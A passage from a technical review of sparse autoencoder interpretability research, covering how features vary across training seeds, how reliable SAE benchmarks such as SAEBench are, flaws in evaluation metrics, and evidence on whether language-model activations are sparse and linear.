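These results give some support to both readings. The share of features that recur falls sharply as the dictionary grows, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less, but the number of recurring features rises from 470 to almost 18,000. At the larger sizes, the more common features were much more likely to recur. The results come from embedding models, so they may not carry over to the layers of a language model that generates text.

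Latents that point in almost the same direction can also be active on different words. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that nearly matched the direction of the largest SAE's latent for words starting with "a". It was active on only 24% of words starting with "ab", compared with 95% for the latent in the largest SAE. More specific latents were active on the other words instead, as in the dog example. Peng and colleagues predict that general latents will return once dictionaries are large enough, as this one did. Here, allowing more active latents in the smaller SAEs also removed the problem.

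More training data makes SAE features more consistent, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, matching features by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. As training data increased from 5 million to 50 million tokens, the share of matched features rose from 2% to 29% for BatchTopK SAEs and from 28% to 47% for ReLU SAEs. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with this much data, so low reconstruction error is only weak evidence that an SAE's features have stabilised.

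These runs may have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. With different seeds, the agreement could be lower.

Training for longer does not remove all the instability either. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their main GPT-2 setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell at first, then leveled off near 8%, or about 1,300 features.

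### Attempts to make runs agree

Since different runs find different features, one remedy is to combine their results. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these atoms explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

The pooled dictionary was not clearly more useful. In tests from SAEBench, its accuracy at detecting a labeled concept with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its automatic interpretation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier detects. During the further training, some of its atoms also drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling requires many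 training runs, and it favors the features that were easiest to find, so a rare feature that only one run in ten discovers would be among the first dropped.

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for image models in 2025. These SAEs restrict each atom to lie near combinations of real data points, which limits how much the seed can affect it. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites a later analysis by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialization and to the metric used to score stability. If all runs start from the same data points, they may agree only because the atoms didn't move far from those points during training.

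Researchers have also trained two SAEs together and penalized them for disagreeing. Because agreement is then part of the objective, it can no longer serve as independent evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss so that directions with little variation count for more, which reduced the instability but made reconstruction much worse.

### Agreement as a standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If features change with the seed, other researchers can't replicate findings about them and must describe thousands of latents again for each new SAE. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may be unattainable, but point out that stability makes even a merely useful decomposition more useful. They also found that well-matched features had similar meanings. A language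 model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs.

The random-network problem is another reason to measure agreement between runs, because agreement can distinguish a trained network from a random one when automatic interpretation scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on an untrained GPT-2. Many latents still received high interpretation scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but almost none were stable across runs. One possible explanation is that a random network mostly passes along the identity of each token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the SAE had latents, so each run could pick a different set.

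SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even when they have learned the right features. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Each run had found nearly all the true features but used its spare latents differently.

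High agreement between seeds is even weaker evidence that features are meaningful. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, apart from their signs, whether or not those directions mean anything. Peng and colleagues changed the data instead of the seed. Principal components from different collections of text typically matched in about 1% of cases and never in more than 15%, while SAE features matched in 26% to 59%. Training on different data is therefore a harder test than changing the seed.

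Even this test can't detect a mistake that every run makes, such as absorption in the dog example, which the sparsity penalty would favor on any text in which dogs are animals. The high stability of ReLU SAEs could partly reflect such a shared bias. In Song and colleagues' small synthetic test with a dictionary of the right size, ReLU SAEs matched one another about as well as they matched the true features, but both scores were well below those for TopK. On GPT-2, where ReLU SAEs match one another best, nobody can measure how well they match the true features.

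Researchers can check whether matched features from different runs do the same thing in the network. Li trained SAEs on two image models, removed one feature at a time, and compared the effect on the model's output with the effect of removing the feature's match from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random atoms.

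The similarity needed to predict a pass was much higher than the usual threshold. Li's rule based on directions alone required a similarity of at least 0.96 between the atoms and 0.71 between the encoder weights. It was wrong for up to 3.4% of the matched pairs, depending on the setting. A rule that compared what the two features add to the activations was wrong for at most 1.3%. Li also shuffled the encoder weights among the latents while keeping every atom in place. No pair passed, even though each atom had a perfect match.

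## Whether architecture matters more than seeds and hyperparameters

In the 2019 comparison of disentanglement methods, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores and the random seed explained 41%. For SAEs, whether architecture matters more than seeds and hyperparameters depends on the outcome measured. Architecture clearly affects how well runs agree with one another and how many known features an SAE recovers. But on common benchmarks, two similar architectures often differ by less than two runs of the same architecture do.

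### SAEBench

Many of these benchmarks come from a single collection. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automatic interpretation | How well a language model predicts a latent's activity from a description |
| Sparse probing | How well one to five latents detect a labeled concept |
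| Absorption | How often other latents take over from the main "starts with S" latent |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property |
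| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few latents harms the detection of one class only |

For SCR, researchers might train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely on gender. They then set the latents most related to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to gender bias that this restores. For TPP, they train one classifier per profession and remove the latents most important to, say, the accountant classifier. If its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points and that of the other classifiers falls by 2, the score is 0.08.

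Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, covering seven architectures, three dictionary sizes and six target values of L0. All used the same data in the same order. Among the largest Gemma SAEs, Matryoshka did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP in the usual L0 range, despite worse reconstruction. Its lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia. Several other architectures, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, were often hard to tell apart.

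Training details can also reverse a ranking. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first released SAEBench, ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than newer designs. After the researchers improved their training method for ReLU SAEs, these showed the most absorption. The researchers think the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents. SAEBench reports no repeated training runs with different seeds, so it can't show how many of its other rankings would hold with a new seed.

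### Scoring the same SAE five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audited most of SAEBench's quality tests, along with sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first scored one published Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these scores, two equally good SAEs scored once each should differ by more than

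$$t_{0.025,4}\, s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

only 5% of the time. Smaller differences could easily be noise.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
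| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, an SAE would need almost twice the score of its rival before the difference meant much. Repeating the tests helps. By Chanin's formula, the threshold falls to about $2.3s$ with three evaluations of each SAE and $1.5s$ with five. (The audit's appendix gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.)

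These thresholds matter for published results. For a GPT-2 SAE that Chanin also tested, the threshold is about 0.024 for sparse probing with one latent and 0.012 for automatic interpretation. When Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from many GPT-2 SAEs, the probing score rose by 0.017 and the interpretation score by 0.032. If each score came from a single evaluation, only the gain in interpretation score is clearly larger than the noise.

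The thresholds account only for noise in the test. A difference above the threshold suggests that two particular SAEs differ, but it doesn't show that their architectures do, because retraining each SAE with a new seed could change the result.

### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automatic interpretation improved steadily. TPP improved when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, but got worse for all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. With 10 latents removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

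Chanin concludes that something is wrong with these tests, since training should improve an SAE. But training may make some aspects of an SAE worse. Karvonen and colleagues had noted that absorption increases with training. If absorption spreads a concept over more latents, removing a fixed number of them removes less of the concept, and a falling score would be correct. Researchers need SAEs of known quality to find out whether the tests measure quality.

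### Checking the tests against known features

Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic dataset with 16,384 known features, using five architectures and seven values of L0. The main measure of quality was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which here pairs each atom with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. A good test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC for features the SAEs had room to learn.

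| Test | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores. Even with 10 removed, it ranked an artificial SAE with perfect atoms and codes below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP correlated with quality more strongly on features the SAEs had no room for, which suggests that it partly measures something else. Chanin recommends that researchers abandon both tests.

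Sparse probing did better, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Sparse probing and automatic interpretation also don't measure the atoms, because they use only the latents' activity. When Chanin shuffled the atoms of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, the probing score went only from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretation score stayed at 0.790. But RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. Researchers who stop using SCR and TPP therefore still need a test like RAVEL that can detect bad atoms.

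### How metrics mislead even when the truth is known

This check relies on MCC, which can mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested MCC and similar metrics on artificial codes built directly from known factors, without training a model. Any wrong score therefore had to come from the metric.

They classified the possible situations along two axes. One is the relationship among the true factors, which may be independent, correlated, or determined by other factors, as voltage is by current and resistance. The other is the relationship between factors and codes. Each code may capture one factor or mix several, and there may be more or fewer codes than factors. They then defined four properties that a good metric should have:

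- Its score should not depend on correlations among the true factors.
- It should penalize the loss of a factor, unless the remaining factors determine the lost one.
- It should not change just because there are more codes than factors.
- It should give random codes a score near zero.

No metric they tested had all four properties.

Correlated factors can inflate MCC because it usually compares codes and factors by their correlation across samples. Suppose the factors $a$ and $b$ have equal variance, and the codes are $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$. If the factors are independent, each code has a correlation of 0.89 with its matched factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 0.99, even though the codes mix them just as much.

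MCC also scores only the matched pairs, so a representation that captures one factor out of ten can get a perfect score. DCI Disentanglement, one of the metrics in the 2019 study, can give mixed codes a high score when there are many of them. For codes that mixed all the factors, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of codes grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. This matters for SAEs, which usually have many latents for each labeled concept researchers test.

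Pure noise had an MCC score of 0.83 in one setting with half as many codes as samples. This is probably an extreme case. By the researchers' approximate formula, noise should score around $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$ with $m$ codes and $n$ samples, or only 0.18 for 4,096 codes and 500 samples. Researchers can check for this problem by scoring random codes alongside the real ones, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend.

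The most robust metric was $R^2$, which measures how well a model can predict the factors from the codes. But if that model is linear, $R^2$ is the same for any invertible linear mixture of the codes, so it can't show whether each factor has its own code.

Only some of these problems affect Chanin's audit. It compares atoms with true directions, so small samples and correlations between features don't distort MCC in the same way. But MCC still doesn't penalize missing features. The artificial SAE with perfect atoms had an MCC of 1 even though it lacked 12,288 of the 16,384 features.

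### Four similar designs with three seeds each

The part of the audit closest to the 2019 analysis compares four versions of the Matryoshka design. Chanin's versions all drew new sizes for the nested groups of latents at every training step, and differed only in how many sizes they drew, from one to four. Chanin trained each version with three seeds and scored every run at nine points during training. For each of 34 scores, Chanin divided the variance into parts due to the version, the seed, and changes within a run.

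| Score | Version | Seed | Within a run | Version's share without the within-run part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
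| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Only seven of the 34 scores had a version share above 0.20, a level that pure noise would reach less than one time in a thousand. The seven were three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents in use, sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL.

The last column, calculated from Chanin's figures, compares only version and seed. It leaves out change within a run because some of that change is real improvement. Even if the version had no effect, its share would average around 0.25, since averages over three seeds still vary by chance. The shares for SCR and sparse probing with one latent are below 0.25, so they provide no evidence that the versions differ.

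For nine of the 34 scores, the best version was different for each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the roughly 13 expected if winners were random, since three seeds would then give three different winners among the four versions 37.5% of the time. Still, a researcher who trained each version once would have found a winner on every test, but often not the same one as with another seed.

The result shows that most of the tests can't reliably detect small improvements, the kind that many new designs offer. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, because these four designs are much more alike than, say, TopK and Matryoshka. The rankings of the four versions also differed from test to test, with an average rank correlation of only 0.08. For the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens, the average was 0.44. But Chanin trained each of those SAEs with only one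 seed, so it's unknown how much of their differences came from the seed.

Barez and colleagues warn that if the difference between two architectures is smaller than the variation between seeds, researchers can't confidently attribute it to architecture. They add that few published comparisons have rigorously checked whether the difference is larger than that variation.

### Where architecture makes a clear difference

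Architecture has a large effect on agreement between runs, as the GPT-2 comparison of ReLU and TopK SAEs showed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared the two on Pythia-160M at an L0 of about 32. ReLU SAEs with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.82 and TopK SAEs had 0.78, a gap well above the standard deviation between pairs of runs, which was 0.01 or less. But Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more than ReLU SAEs on the same model, so the effect also seems to depend on training.

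Architecture also strongly affects the recovery of known features. In one synthetic test, TopK recovered them best. But the ranking of architectures changed between studies, so this effect depends on other settings too.

Seeds hardly affect reconstruction. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), explained variance had a standard deviation of about 0.001 across seeds. Reconstruction is therefore easy to measure precisely, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it does not reliably predict performance on other tests.

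Matryoshka has the best benchmark evidence for a real advantage. Two of its five wins in SAEBench were on SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using, and the sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range. Its wins on absorption and RAVEL are more convincing.

### Architecture mixed up with width and L0

Many comparisons change other settings along with the architecture. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight kinds of SAE on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello. With each kind's default settings, L0 (the number of active latents) ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, which could by itself explain a difference between two kinds. The paper therefore uses versions with an L0 close to 219. Scores for reconstructing the board from the latents still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, which suggests that L0 was not the only cause of the differences.

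Published SAEs often don't allow such matching. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compared its design with a Matryoshka SAE only at about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 40, because no other Matryoshka SAE was available. Its design did best on sae-probes at an L0 of 320, so a comparison at 40 could miss its main strength.

Matching L0 may not be enough either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low. If all the designs are compared at such an L0, the comparison measures how well they perform at a bad setting. The effect of architecture can also depend on dictionary size. In SAEBench, absorption got clearly worse in larger dictionaries for every architecture except Matryoshka, so Matryoshka's lead depended on the number of latents.

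### A factorial study

To separate these effects, researchers could train every combination of architecture, dictionary size and L0 with several seeds. This is called a factorial design. They could then model each score as

$$y = \mu + A + W + L + (AW + AL + WL + AWL) + S + E,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $A$ is the effect of architecture, $W$ of dictionary size, $L$ of L0, $S$ of the training seed and $E$ of the test's own seed. The terms in brackets are interactions, such as Matryoshka's growing advantage in larger dictionaries. With only one run for each combination, nobody can separate the seed from the interaction $AWL$. To separate $S$ from $E$, researchers would also have to score each SAE more than once.

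Testing every combination of six architectures, three dictionary sizes, five values of L0 and five seeds would require 450 SAEs, about twice as many as SAEBench. Chanin needed around three hours on one H100 GPU to train an SAE with 32,768 latents on 300 million tokens. At that rate, training all 450 would take about 1,350 hours, and SAEBench's tests would add one or two hours for each SAE. Several research groups could afford this, at least for one layer of a small model.

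The researchers should also tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, with the same tuning budget, so that no design loses because of a poor setting. They should match SAEs on the L0 they actually reach, because designs with a sparsity penalty often miss their target. The seed should change both the order of the data and the starting weights. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* is a good model for the statistics. It uses 13 seeds for each design, changes one factor at a time, and includes preregistered main comparisons.

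The resulting percentages would depend on the architectures and settings in the study. Adding one very bad architecture would increase the share due to architecture, and testing a wider range of L0 would increase the share due to L0. The 2019 percentages have the same limitation. It would therefore help to report how often a random run of one architecture beats a random run of another at the same dictionary size and L0.

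As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it:

| Study | Architectures | Dictionary sizes | L0 values | Repeated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | 7 | 3 | 6 | No |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) | 5 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Chanin's Matryoshka comparison | 4 versions of one | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Beyond SAEs* | Several | 3 | 3 | Yes |

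*Beyond SAEs* comes closest. It trains SAEs on Pythia-160M with each combination of dictionary size and L0, and reports reconstruction, agreement between seeds, and the numbers of dead and duplicate atoms. Running SAEBench's tests on the same SAEs would provide much of the missing evidence. But Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model as small as Pythia-160M represents many of the labeled concepts only weakly, so a larger model would be better.

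## Whether language-model activations are sparse and linear

SAEs can find a network's variables only if the network stores them in a form that an SAE can represent. The usual assumption is that an activation is approximately

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength. This combines four claims:

- Each concept has its own direction.
- One number, the strength, is enough to describe each concept.
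- Only a few concepts are present at a time.
- The contributions of different concepts simply add up.

A network could satisfy some of these claims and not others. For example, each activation could be a sum of a few concepts, but representing each concept could take two numbers.

### Evidence that concepts are directions

Barez and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that at least some concepts are directions. Linear probes can detect a wide range of concepts in many models. Adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behavior as intended. Finally, researchers have used SAEs to find millions of latents in large models. Many of these latents have clearer meanings than single neurons, and some affect the output.

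The evidence from linear probes is weaker than it may seem, because a probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model doesn't represent it along a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe on an early layer predicted this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

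A linear probe can accurately read a variable even when the network stores it along a curve. If the counts were evenly spaced around a half circle from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$, the horizontal coordinate would fall steadily from one end to the other, and a linear probe using only this coordinate would have an $R^2$ of $96/\pi^4 \approx 0.986$. An accurate probe therefore shows that a variable can be read from a direction, but not that the network stores the variable along that direction.

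Peng and colleagues test the assumption as a whole. They prove that if every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a well-behaved dictionary, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then no other dictionary can describe all activations with fewer than $K$ features each. A dictionary smaller than the true one would need at least $2K$ features for some activations. This result goes further than Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which compares only dictionaries of equal size.

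The condition on combinations is demanding, though, because every set of $K$ features has to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. Colored shapes violate this condition because a shape has only one color, so a dictionary with one atom per combination could be sparser than the true one.

In Peng and colleagues' experiments on embedding models, many features recurred across dictionary sizes and training texts, as the theory predicts. This is some of the best evidence for the assumption that activations are sparse and linear, but it is indirect, because activations that formed tight clusters might also produce recurring atoms even if they weren't sums of features.

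### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenged the claim that one number per concept is enough. To distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary features, it defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. Dog breeds would also be reducible if each had its own direction, because a dog has only one breed. A continuous circle is irreducible. However we rotate it, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

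Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found that the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples, but one possibility they mention is that few exist.

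They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. For Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

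These experiments show that a position on the circle can determine the answer, but not that the positions *between* days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether they do, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, by moving an activation around the circle at constant speed in an early layer. Activations in later layers barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model were switching from one day to the next.

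Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation toward Tuesday, so the gaps between days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then changed the activation in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle, along a direction that separates late from early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

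The gaps do not seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved toward the center as the prompt became less certain. Each day therefore behaves much like an ordinary one-dimensional feature whose strength falls with uncertainty. Seven such features would be reducible by Engels and colleagues' strict definition, because no two occur together. An SAE could represent them with seven atoms and one latent active at a time.

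This makes the best-known counterexample less of a problem for SAEs. But there are only seven days, so their representation is especially likely to be discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as color. They also found that the output scores of the weekday words caused part, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

### How an SAE tiles a curve

The character count is a stronger counterexample, since it takes many values and the model uses the whole curve. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of an activation in the six-dimensional space with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Representing 150 distinguishable counts along a single direction would need a very wide range of strengths, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve avoids both problems.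 It also lets attention heads rotate the representation of the count to line it up with that of the line width, and so detect that the line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Ten of its latents covered the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and two were active for most character counts.

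A circle shows how this kind of tiling arises. Suppose a continuous quantity places the activation at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with every angle equally likely, and an SAE can use one latent at a time. If the nearest atom is at an angle $\delta$ from the activation, the best reconstruction gives that atom a strength of $\cos\delta$ and leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\delta$. With $n$ evenly spaced atoms, the average error is

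$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right),$$

which is 5% of the squared length for 8 atoms and 1.3% for 16. Adding atoms keeps reducing the error, so a large SAE can end up with many latents for this one quantity.

The formula depends on the number of atoms but not on where the first one is. Turning all the atoms by 10 degrees leaves the error and L0 unchanged, although each latent now responds to a different range of angles. If the SAE can use two latents at a time, any ring of atoms with gaps of less than 180 degrees can reconstruct every point exactly, even if the spacing is uneven. Two training runs could therefore settle on different tilings, and neither would be more correct.

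This freedom would not exist for seven separate days, because with one active latent, seven atoms reconstruct the days perfectly only if each atom points in the direction of a different day.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that SAEs vary with the seed partly because different tilings can be equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for unstable features in a shared subspace. This is plausible but can't account for every mismatch. On a flat circle, if two runs each learned eight evenly spaced atoms, all of them would count as matches under the usual similarity threshold, even though their latents respond to different ranges. Curves that twist through more dimensions could produce actual mismatches. Gurnee and colleagues also found their count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests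 that the tiling isn't always arbitrary. The ends of the curve, or especially common counts, may have fixed the tiles' positions.

An SAE could also represent a curve without dividing it into pieces, by using a small group of latents that together span the space containing the curve, with the same group active at every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. They tested for it on synthetic mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with many more, they spread each shape over redundant latents.

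SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B did not capture curves compactly either. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs and found that reconstruction of a concept kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupied. When the concept was the year, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The description of a single latent would not show that the model arranges years along a curve.

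Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried to recover the groups afterward. They estimated which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. For colors, days and temperatures, this separated the groups more clearly than similarity between atoms, the measure Engels and colleagues had used. They also found a previously unknown group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

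### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

If activations were sums of a few directions, larger SAEs should eventually reconstruct them almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that reconstruction error instead seemed to level off above zero as SAEs grew. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated what this error consists of, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

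They split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. A feature that has no latent yet adds $z_i d_i$ to the error. If a linear probe can read $z_i$, a linear function can predict this contribution, so the feature should mostly end up in the predictable part. The predictable part was about half of the error on average, but ranged from 15% to 72%. In the middle layers, it shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed roughly constant at a given L0. The remainder shrank when more latents could be active.

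The remainder also seemed to contain less that an SAE could learn. A new SAE trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small. A better method for computing the codes reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly affected the remainder.

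Some of the remainder may come from concepts that don't fit the assumption. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite work by Csordás and colleagues, who found "onion-like" features, which no linear subspace contains, in small recurrent networks. But an SAE is nonlinear, so it could produce such a remainder even if the activations were perfect sparse sums. In one test, the SAE's reconstruction predicted half of the remainder, so the leveling off is not strong evidence against the assumption.

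Another of their tests supports it. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical strength when present, then each feature adds roughly a fixed amount to the activation's squared length. A linear function should then predict the squared length, and it did so almost perfectly for whole activations but less well for the remainder.

The usual way of reporting error can make SAEs look much better than they are. In many models, a few activation values are so large that one direction accounts for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how well SAEs reconstruct activations outside that direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an SAE with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained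 share ranged from 12% to 33%.

The SAEs still did better than principal component analysis with 64 components, even when the components could differ between inputs. This supports the claim that a few concepts at a time account for much of an activation. Delisle and Tan's SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones might leave less unexplained.

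### When a single direction is split between latents

Delisle and Tan also found seed dependence where the concept is as simple as the assumption requires. The dominant direction is a single line, which one latent could represent. But a TopK SAE can also build it from several atoms whose other components cancel, as in

$$\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,(1, 0).$$

The reconstruction is equally good, and TopK doesn't penalize the extra latent as long as the total stays within $k$, so each run can find a different set of atoms. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

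This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that removing unstable features did less damage. But they compared random sets of features, and Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more reproducible. The exceptions were concentrated at the very top of the importance ranking, where researchers often look first.

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations raised the share of these top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The penalty favors a single aligned atom because a combination of partly aligned atoms needs larger latent values. The seed dependence of these latents therefore came from the SAE's objective, not from curvature in the network's representation. Training on activations without the dominant direction also made the most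 important latents much more reproducible. Across the whole dictionary, though, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match, so most of the seed dependence must have other causes.

### Concepts that are present most of the time

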